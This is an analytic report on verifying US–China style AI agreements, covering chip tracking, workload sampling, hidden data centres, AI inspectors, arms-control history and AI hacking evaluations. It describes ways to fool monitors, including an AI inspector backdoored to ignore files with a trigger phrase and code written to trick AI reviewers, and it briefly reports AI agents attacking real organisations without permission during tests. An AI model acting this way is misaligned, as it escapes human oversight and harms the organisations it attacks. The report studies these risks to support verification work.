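The limit also goes out of date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level each year. At that rate, after two years a run about one-ninth the size could produce an equally capable model without anyone having to declare it.

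### Finding the chips

The simplest approach is for owners to register their chips, and for inspectors to visit, count the chips and install cameras at the gates to make sure none leave. None of this needs new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could set up a register in less than a year and joint monitoring of the gates in less than two.

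A chip can also help prove its own location. Several servers send it a message and time its reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracts the key can send replies from somewhere else. In February 2026 the Emirati company G42 announced plans to build a system for securing its American chips. An American official described it as a voluntary pilot of cryptographic tracking and checks on users (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*). G42 wants to keep buying American chips, which gives it a reason to cooperate that a rival state may not have.

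Satellites can photograph large buildings and detect their heat, but they struggle to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one. Electricity use helps identify the biggest sites, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A site with 5,000 draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could probably hide it. At the rate assumed above, those 5,000 chips could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about two months. They would need 19 months to reach a limit ten times higher, so a looser limit would be considerably easier to police.

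A state could also spread one training run across twenty hidden sites of that size. This might cost 30 per cent more than using a single site, which a government could afford. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings, because fewer than 20 plants make the chips that matter.

### Checking what the chips did

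Most designs for checking a running data centre depend on repeating small samples of its work. In outline:

1. The operator records the code, data and settings it used, along with regular snapshots of the model.
2. It gives the inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if someone changed them.
3. Network taps, which are devices that copy data passing between chips or out of the building, provide separate fingerprints of what the chips sent.
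4. The inspectors pick segments of the work at random.
5. A separate, secured cluster of chips repeats those segments and checks that the results match.

If the operator has falsified a share f of the segments and the inspectors repeat n of them, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When 5 per cent are false, 60 samples give a 95 per cent chance of catching the operator, but the same chance requires about 300 samples when only 1 per cent are false.

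The formula assumes that the comparison is reliable. Chips can round numbers slightly differently each time they do the same calculation, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, which a cheat might exploit. An operator could also declare a deliberately slow program, run a faster version and use the spare time for something else. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the unsolved problems.

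The two sides also have to trust the cluster that repeats the work. Earlier proposals needed a data centre that both could trust not to leak secrets, which might take one to six years to arrange. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, instead has each side supply hardware it trusts, and then cross-checks the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar approach to the tap on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The device copies the traffic with simple optical splitters, so neither side has to trust the other's processor. A small team of engineers could probably build a demonstration version in a few months.

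Some hardware is already being tested. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system with network taps and a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also supplied the hardware for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which tries to use the electric current an H200 draws to check whether the chip is doing the work its operator declared. The recordings include the sort of cheating inspectors would face, with training hidden inside work declared as serving users.

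Power readings alone may not be enough. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody was trying to fool it. A state might be able to disguise a training run by spending about 20 per cent more on it.

Another option is to make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, but the slow connections would usually make training a large model too slow. Cameras could confirm that nobody had changed the cables. However, researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, which could make this method useless.

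The chips could provide the most detailed evidence. Some H100s can already prove which program they are running while keeping its data secret, though it isn't clear that this protection would withstand a determined government. Designers have also proposed circuits that count a chip's operations. One design described by Ansari would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors, but nobody has built a working prototype. A rival would also have to believe that the finished chip matched its design, and examining the whole structure of an advanced chip would destroy it, as Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

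In principle, a mathematical proof could show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven open problems that must be solved to make this practical. Proving which version of a model was running looks easier, and participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that current methods could do it. Companies have their own reasons to want this, since it would help them detect tampering.

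### Looking for sites nobody declared

Taps and sensors work only where somebody has installed them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design like Cankaya's. The paper leaves secret data centres out of scope but calls them a "very important, upstream problem".

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers them the hardest problem. The paper lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing a ban on certain kinds of AI research, such as the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Such a ban would be much harder to check than a limit on large training runs. About half of the algorithmic advances used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop, and no known method could reliably find every cluster that small. A large secret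 training run, by contrast, would need thousands of chips, the money to pay for them and people to install them.

Those people are probably the best source of evidence. Scher suggests copying an American financial regulator that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers, and intelligence agencies could watch for unusual hiring or chip purchases. These methods are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty and watched them closely.

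### How many years?

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. Each could provide separate evidence, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. The times below come mostly from the 2024 estimates in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The figures for operation counters come from Ansari, and those for the quickest off-chip devices come from Harack and colleagues.

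| Layer | Estimated time until ready | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | 1–5 years for most; for operation counters, 18 months to 4 years of development and 4 more to spread | A rival may not trust the manufacturer, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Perhaps months for simple devices; 2–5 years for tamper-proof ones that can also control a chip | Showing that the traffic came only from declared work |
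| Power sensors and repeated samples | 1–2 years for sensors; 1–5 years for repeating work | Catching programs designed to fool the check |
| Whistleblower programmes | Now | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Now | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Now | Agencies can't easily share their evidence |

The 2024 estimates are rough, and most were made with low confidence. They also assume political will on the scale of America's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. No such political will has emerged, so the technology is not necessarily two years closer than it was in 2024. In August 2026 IFP judged that none of it was mature and that, on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on it.

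Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale, from deployable now to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring are deployable now, while operation counters still need research. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature: operation counters, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and hardware that enforces limits. Controls built into chips are feasible partly because few companies can make advanced chips, but that may not remain true for much longer than it would take to develop the controls.

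### Could inspectors start now?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is fairly hopeful, because giving inspectors access can often substitute for technology. If two governments agreed to stop training altogether, inspectors could check that the chips were unplugged, or even stacked on a table. They could also read the developers' code, though that would expose valuable secrets.

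Harack and colleagues conclude that we can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. IFP thinks an agreement made now would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, agrees in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), and adds that better tools would let the data centres turn back on.

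People disagree mostly because they have different agreements in mind. Present tools could probably check a general shutdown at known sites. They are much less suited to the agreement between the United States and China described above, because it lets both sides keep their data centres running. The two governments would have to show each other their code or accept that they might miss a good deal of cheating. A warning system with gaps might still be worth having, but neither government would want to give up much for it.

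### AI as an inspector

AI could itself do some of the checking, both for agreements about AI and for agreements about other things. It could sort satellite images, look for gaps in a data centre's logs or read computer code.

Using AI to read code is the closest to practical use. Companies already use AI to look for bugs and security holes, and Scher suggests adapting these tools to flag banned research without showing the code to a human inspector. IFP describes an AI inspector that could read a rival's secret files, report only whether it had found a breach, and then have its memory wiped, which can't be done with a human inspector.

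Lawfare argues that software has another advantage, because both sides can inspect it "down to the byte" before they give it access to any secrets. The non-profit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated such mutual inspection. But the method works best for ordinary programs, because a large AI model contains billions of numbers that nobody can read like lines of code. Norvia could check all the software surrounding Palen's AI inspector and still not know whether Palen had trained the model to ignore any file containing a particular phrase.

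A dishonest developer might also write code that tricks the AI reviewer, or keep some of its code out of the review. The reviewer's success at finding planted violations would be better evidence that it can handle this than its success at finding accidental bugs. War on the Rocks warns that an AI good enough to spot a violation in a set of logs can also infer secrets from them.

### What faster AI would speed up

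AI progress should help most with the software. Coding agents could write programs that compare network traffic with declared work, or that predict how much power a declared training run should use. They could also look for ways to break each design so engineers can fix it.

Manufacturing is harder to speed up. There were probably a few million high-performance AI chips in the world in 2024, and making enough sensors for them could take up to two years. Operation counters would take longer because they require new chips. On Ansari's figures, they would need five and a half to eight years to be developed and become widespread. If AI halved the development time, the total would still be four and three-quarter to six years. The time needed for the new chips to spread could be shortened only by replacing old chips faster or by building so many new ones that the old ones hardly matter.

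Hostile testing also takes time. AI can try thousands of digital attacks on a network tap, but someone still has to drill into its case and tamper with its cables. Each government will want its own specialists to run these tests, and may not share the results with the other.

IFP wants an American consortium of government, companies and philanthropists to organise this work. The consortium would provide shared test hardware, since a single rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million. It would eventually build a data centre designed for verification, and it would also run a contest in which each team gets a small cluster and signs mock agreements with the others. Teams could win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP also proposes separate research programmes at DARPA and the National Science Foundation.

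The contest would turn part of treaty verification into a task whose results can be checked. It would not cover secret data centres or, probably, the most inventive tricks of a national intelligence agency.

### When the cheat has better AI too

Some researchers worry that very capable AI would defeat these systems. Security specialists often plan for an attack by about 1,000 skilled people with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a future government might instead use 100,000 AI systems, each about as good as a human expert or better. These AI systems might find flaws in a tamper-proof case or break the encryption that protects its messages.

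The inspectors would also have AI, and could use it to find and repair the same flaws. That may be enough for software, which they can update in a day. It is less reassuring for hardware, because an attacker's AI might improve every few months while the device in the data centre stays there for years. This is a reason to prefer simple external devices, which inspectors can replace, to features built permanently into chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is probably futile to try to design a system now that could withstand superintelligence.

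AI progress could also weaken the methods that are ready today. Whistleblowers and interviews work because a secret project needs many skilled people, any of whom might talk. Scher expects AI to do much, and perhaps all, of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any researchers. Governments could watch AI systems more closely than they can ethically watch people, but only on chips they know about. If Norvia and Palen wait until the technical tools are ready, they may have lost most of the human sources they were relying on to reveal hidden sites.

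## How long did verification take to catch up with earlier weapons?

Governments have usually taken more than ten years after a new weapon appeared to reach a verifiable treaty limiting it. Chemical weapons took 78 years, and biological weapons still have no verifiable treaty. But the means of verification often existed well before the treaty, so better instruments would have removed only part of the delay.

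### The dates

The table shows the time from a weapon's first use or test to the signing of the first treaty that relied on workable verification. Several of the dates are debatable.

| Weapon or activity | First use or test | First workable check | First treaty relying on it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern battleships | 1906 | Spies and newspapers, from the start | 1922, Washington Naval Treaty | 16 years |
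| Nuclear tests above ground | 1945 | Aircraft that collect fallout, 1949 | 1963, partial test ban | 18 years |
| Underground nuclear tests | 1957 | Seismology, late 1960s | 1974 for the largest tests, 1996 for all | 17 and 39 years |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1957 | Satellite photographs, 1960s | 1972, first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements | 15 years |
| Mobile intermediate-range missiles | 1976 | Inspectors and sensors at the factory gate, mid-1980s | 1987, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 11 years |
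| Chemical weapons | 1915 | Visits to chemical plants, no clear date | 1993, Chemical Weapons Convention | 78 years |
| Biological weapons | By 1940 | None that governments accept | None | 86 years so far |
| Stored nuclear warheads | 1945 | None that governments accept | None | 81 years so far |

The 1963 and 1972 nuclear agreements didn't provide for inspectors. Each side watched the other with its own equipment, which diplomats call "national technical means". The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections either, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles but let both sides keep the warheads. The 1996 test ban has never entered into force.

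### Three inspections or seven?

In September 1957 the United States carried out the first nuclear explosion that stayed entirely underground. No fallout escaped for aircraft to collect, so the only sign that reached other countries was a tremor. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe how scientists and diplomats then spent six years arguing about what a tremor could tell them. (A CTBT is a comprehensive test ban treaty.)

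An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, where rock slips along a fault, the ground first moves down at some stations. The experts who met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 accepted no other way to tell the two apart, but background noise could hide the first movement of a weak tremor. The method also depended on honest station operators, because a government could make an explosion look like an earthquake by swapping a few wires in its own instruments.

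The experts recommended a British compromise of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships. They thought it would correctly identify 90 per cent of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion (equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT). The Soviets estimated that this would leave 20 unexplained tremors a year, while the Americans estimated 100. On-site inspections were meant for these tremors. An American participant explained in an oral history published by ADST (2016) that if "a wiggle on the seismograph" looked suspicious, you could send a team to the spot.

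New American tests soon made verification look harder. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. Albert Latter, a physicist, calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity might make its signal 300 times weaker. A government panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely.

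Romney's figure turned out to be badly wrong. According to Richards and Zavales, the true number was about zero. He had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what a good network could detect. He had also apparently used a formula from Nevada to convert the magnitude of a tremor, m, into the size of the explosion in kilotons, Y:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y

By this formula, a tremor of magnitude 4.75 meant an explosion of about 19 kilotons. But tremors travel differently through different rock, and at the main Soviet test site the relationship was later found to be closer to

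m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

The same tremor there indicated an explosion of only 2.5 kilotons. Small Soviet tests were therefore much easier to detect than the Americans thought. An early clue came in 1960, when the Soviet Union reported that 660 tons of ordinary explosive had shaken the ground as much as a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. The report was about right, but Latter refused to accept it without more details.

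Meanwhile, the two governments argued over how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory each year. In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 and the Soviet Union offered three. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union withdrew that offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". After the Cuban missile crisis it again offered two or three, and in February 1963 the United States came down to seven, partly because better records had cut the expected number of unexplained Soviet tremors above magnitude 4.75 to between 10 and 15 a year. But The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time that the United States still worried about secret tests below five kilotons.

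Scientists couldn't settle the choice between three and seven inspections, because it depended on a political judgement about how good a chance of catching a secret test was enough. Suppose there are 12 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors pick sites at random. Three inspections have a 25 per cent chance of finding it, and seven have a 58 per cent chance. If three of the tremors are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to 62 and 95 per cent. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors. Members of the Kennedy administration couldn't agree on the number of inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

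Agreeing on five inspections probably wouldn't have saved the comprehensive ban. The two sides hadn't agreed how inspections would work, and Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have approved the treaty. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They then finished the treaty within ten days.

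Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. By the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. Technical limits therefore explain roughly the first ten years of the 39-year wait for a comprehensive ban. The fear that countries would hide tests in cavities lasted longer, but there were reasons to doubt that this would be easy. An American project to try it had spent more than $3.2 million by 1965 without starting to dig the cavity.

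### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) base a more general explanation on the Soviet complaint about spies. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they argue that inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that they help the other side win a war, and that often no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Suppose Palen could secretly develop a new weapon, and Norvia offers it a deal not to. In a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, Palen will keep the deal if

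[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

where p is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds before Norvia can react, d is the chance that Norvia detects an unsuccessful attempt, S is the benefit Palen loses if the deal collapses, G is what the weapon would gain it and k is the cost of trying. If p is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1, Norvia needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detection. If the weapon is worth twice as much to Palen, Norvia needs 89 per cent.

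Palen also has a limit on how much inspection it can accept, because inspectors who look everywhere learn where its air defences are weak, which might tempt Norvia to attack. If inspections with more than a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating would reveal too much, the two countries can reach a deal on the lesser weapon but not on the more valuable one. If inspections revealed only whether Palen was cheating, the two countries in the model could always find a deal.

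The battleship treaty didn't need inspections because nobody can hide a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required them. Britain opposed such inspections between the world wars, partly because they would have exposed how little it had in its military stores, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Iraq is a stronger case, since it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 and still obstructed inspectors. The inspectors wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that hid weapons programmes, but the same office also protected him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

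The INF Treaty is the best example of checking compliance without revealing much else. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", until its own officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* explains how a narrower check worked. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted missile, the SS-25, with the same first stage as the banned SS-20, so American engineers designed a kind of X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through a closed canister and reveal little else. They began looking for ways to monitor factory exits in late 1983, four years before the two countries signed the treaty. The Soviet Union later complained that some of the images were a few centimetres larger than agreed.

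Besides the sensor, the Soviet position on inspections changed. By 1986 Soviet political leaders had come to suspect that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide disorganisation. The leaders then offered more access than the United States would accept.

### Was the trade-off really to blame?

The trade-off between openness and security probably explains a good deal of the delay for chemical and biological weapons. Until the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union accepted chemical weapons inspections only in principle and wanted them to be voluntary. In 1984 the American Defense Department wanted unimpeded access to government sites, but the State Department, the military chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that other countries would get the same access to American sites.

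The technology made the trade-off worse for biological weapons. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, so an inspector has to look closely at a process that may be a company's most valuable secret. Coe and Vaynman's appendix cites research finding that in 1991 the United States declined to strengthen inspections mainly to protect its own biodefence programme, even after the discovery of an enormous secret Soviet weapons programme. The talks that failed in 2001 also involved disputes over company secrets and export controls.

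The trade-off explains missiles less well. Coe and Vaynman compare a 1964 proposal to freeze American and Soviet missile numbers, which failed, with the SALT agreements of 1972, which succeeded. They credit satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers without inspections. But American satellites had returned photographs since 1960, so the change must have been that satellites improved. A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in their appendix, and by 1972 it had largely caught up. Both changes happened over the same period, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

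Governments also sign treaties for reasons that have little to do with verification. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) presents arms control partly as a way for the two superpowers to contain challenges to their dominance. If either is right, no powerful government wanted the treaty in question during some of the years counted in the table.

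### Who does the inspecting?

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used it in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* to compare how governments arranged their inspections.

Treaties between two countries used the countries' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation 47 per cent of the time, which makes sense because a hundred governments can't inspect each other as easily as two can. The organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means are in two-party treaties.

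An AI agreement between the United States and China could therefore begin with American and Chinese inspectors, while a wider one would probably have to wait for a new organisation. The database can't show how long setting one up would take or whether the arrangements it records worked well. It also includes only agreements that governments concluded. A right written into a treaty may also go unused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that governments have tended not to demand special inspections when the suspected cheat has a powerful protector.

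### Does the record apply to AI?

The six completed lags in the table have a midpoint of 16 or 17 years, if underground tests count from the 1974 treaty. It would be a poor forecast to add that to ChatGPT's release in 2022 and expect an AI treaty in 2038 or 2039, because there are only a handful of cases and the same two rivals negotiated most of them. The starting dates are also rather arbitrary. Counting long-range missiles from Germany's V-2 in 1944, for example, would lengthen their lag from 15 years to 28.

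Selection also distorts the record, because signed treaties tend to cover things that were fairly easy to check. Studying only those treaties makes verification look quicker than it is. But a long lag doesn't prove that checking was difficult, because governments had little reason to develop ways to verify treaties they didn't want.

Some of the quickest successes also relied on satellites and fallout-collecting aircraft, which governments would have built for spying even without a treaty. Intelligence agencies have reasons to watch data centres too, but their satellites can't show what the chips are computing, which is what an AI agreement most needs to check.

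Large data centres are big and fixed in place, like missile silos, but they can do both permitted and forbidden work with the same equipment, as fermenters can. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while a cluster of AI chips can train either a medical model or one for cyberattacks. They note that the chemical convention's inspection procedures have largely held up since 1997, whereas AI procedures would need constant revision.

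The National Institute for Public Policy goes further, arguing that counting and capping weapons doesn't suit a general-purpose technology like AI. That is a good objection to a treaty limiting what AI can do, but a weaker one to limits on large training runs, since inspectors can at least count chips. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compared 24 tools used by nuclear inspectors with possible AI equivalents. A database of public information looked feasible soon, but compulsory lists of hardware would need an international body that doesn't exist.

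### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues in War on the Rocks that better monitoring could make an AI agreement harder to reach. He has in mind the deal described earlier, in which the United States and China monitor each other's large training runs. The trouble could build up like this:

1. One state hands over records of how it uses its chips. The other state's AI combines them with satellite images, power use and hiring, and works out how a laboratory schedules its experiments or how quickly the state could mobilise its chips for an emergency.
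2. The first state fears this and hands over less.
3. The other state becomes less sure that nobody is cheating.
4. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks.
5. Stricter checks need more access, which increases the original fear of spying.

Stored records add to the problem, because a government has to consider both what AI can learn from them today and what future AI might learn.

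In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better AI lets Norvia detect cheating with less access, but it also lets Norvia learn more secrets from the access it gets. A deal becomes easier only if the first effect is larger, and Daley has no measurements of either. Satellites helped in 1972 because they improved detection without anyone having to hand over records. Using AI to interpret Norvia's own satellite pictures could help in much the same way. The danger Daley describes is greatest when the AI analyses records that Palen has to provide.

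Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means separating the answer about compliance from everything else and letting the inspected side check what information leaves the site. The sensor at Votkinsk did something like this, but its task was easier because the banned missile differed from the permitted one in a few measurable dimensions. Nobody has found an equally simple difference between a forbidden training run and permitted work. Daley cites research that reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but says this doesn't show the method would work against a hostile state.

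Daley also wants the two sides to test equipment together before they negotiate a treaty. For nuclear tests, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades jointly developing and testing methods that governments later built into the 1996 ban. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that and proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially. Joint equipment tests might have corrected the earthquake estimates before negotiators gave up on banning underground tests in 1963, but they wouldn't have settled whether to accept three inspections or seven.

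## How far have dangerous abilities come by comparison?

Hacking has advanced furthest. By late 2026 the best AI models could break into a well-secured simulated company network in every attempt they finished, and attackers were using cruder AI tools on real networks. The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. During tests, AI agents have also attacked real organisations without permission, though none is known to have permanently escaped human control. Among coordination abilities, only forecasting has made comparable progress.

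### Hacking tasks by length

The longest record of AI hacking comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which often tests models before release. AISI measures task horizons as METR does, but on self-contained security problems and at a success rate of 80 per cent.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. In November 2025 AISI thought that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had changed its estimate to 4.7 months. If d is the doubling time in months, the horizon grows over a year by a factor of

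2^(12/d)

so the first estimate implies growth of 2.8 times a year and the second 5.9 times.

Even the second estimate soon looked too slow. At that pace, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 40 minutes in half a year, though this comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time. But Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and AISI thinks each would take an expert more than eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well.

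AISI admits that six long tasks are very few. It timed experts on only just over a third of all the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limits how much text a model can read and write on each task, which keeps results comparable over the years but understates what a model can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The trend before Mythos Preview is fairly solid, because the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. The current horizon is much less certain, except that it is longer than these tasks can measure.

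### From a weak network to a secure one

A real attack usually requires many steps across several computers, so AISI also builds simulated networks called ranges. In the first one, The Last Ones, an attacker who already has a foothold in a company's network must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

| Range | Defences | First models to solve it | Successful attempts |
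|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10; a later version managed 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment | Weak | Later version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Strong automatic protection, no human defenders | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 |

The first result was less sudden than it looks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A test that counts only complete attacks would have shown no ability in the older model, even though it completed half the steps on average.

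The first two ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months building it, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and gave it the kind of security a careful company would have. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models in the table had solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

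Engadget's headline figure of five hours was for the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The true success rate could be below 100 per cent despite twelve successes out of twelve, since a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of such a streak.

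Some of the test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a standard Windows security feature was off because it clashed with the simulation. The network was small and had no real users, and nobody was watching for intruders. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended, though they still had no login details. Future versions of the test will correct this.

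The models might have done better with more money, better software around them or a person guiding them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation or get past a good security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

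### OpenAI's danger ratings

AI companies also judge danger themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for several kinds of risk. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the danger. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal.

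OpenAI first treated a released model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, after experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. Astra also scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI suspected it might have seen some of the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

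The two announcements came 25 days apart, and much of the work in between was testing. A rating's date therefore shows when the company had enough evidence to be convinced, which may be some time after the ability appeared.

Models with a Critical rating still fail against some targets. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which also has the rating, succeeded in 53.5 per cent of attempts on a set of recently disclosed browser flaws, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. It also found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. Two weeks later AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Zero Energy every time, so the term "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of targets.

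### What attackers use

The AI tools that attackers use are much less impressive than the models in these tests. The NCSC has recorded several intrusions since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous AI tools, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Some of these tools are free to download, and security teams use them to test their own defences. The attackers exploited simple weaknesses that organisations had neglected for years, not newly discovered flaws, but they did it much faster than a person could.

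Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes two more ambitious cases. In the first, a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2025, AI did nearly all the work. The second is a reported attack by suspected Chinese actors on several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber defence, so it has a reason to exaggerate the threat, but the NCSC's account is consistent with this.

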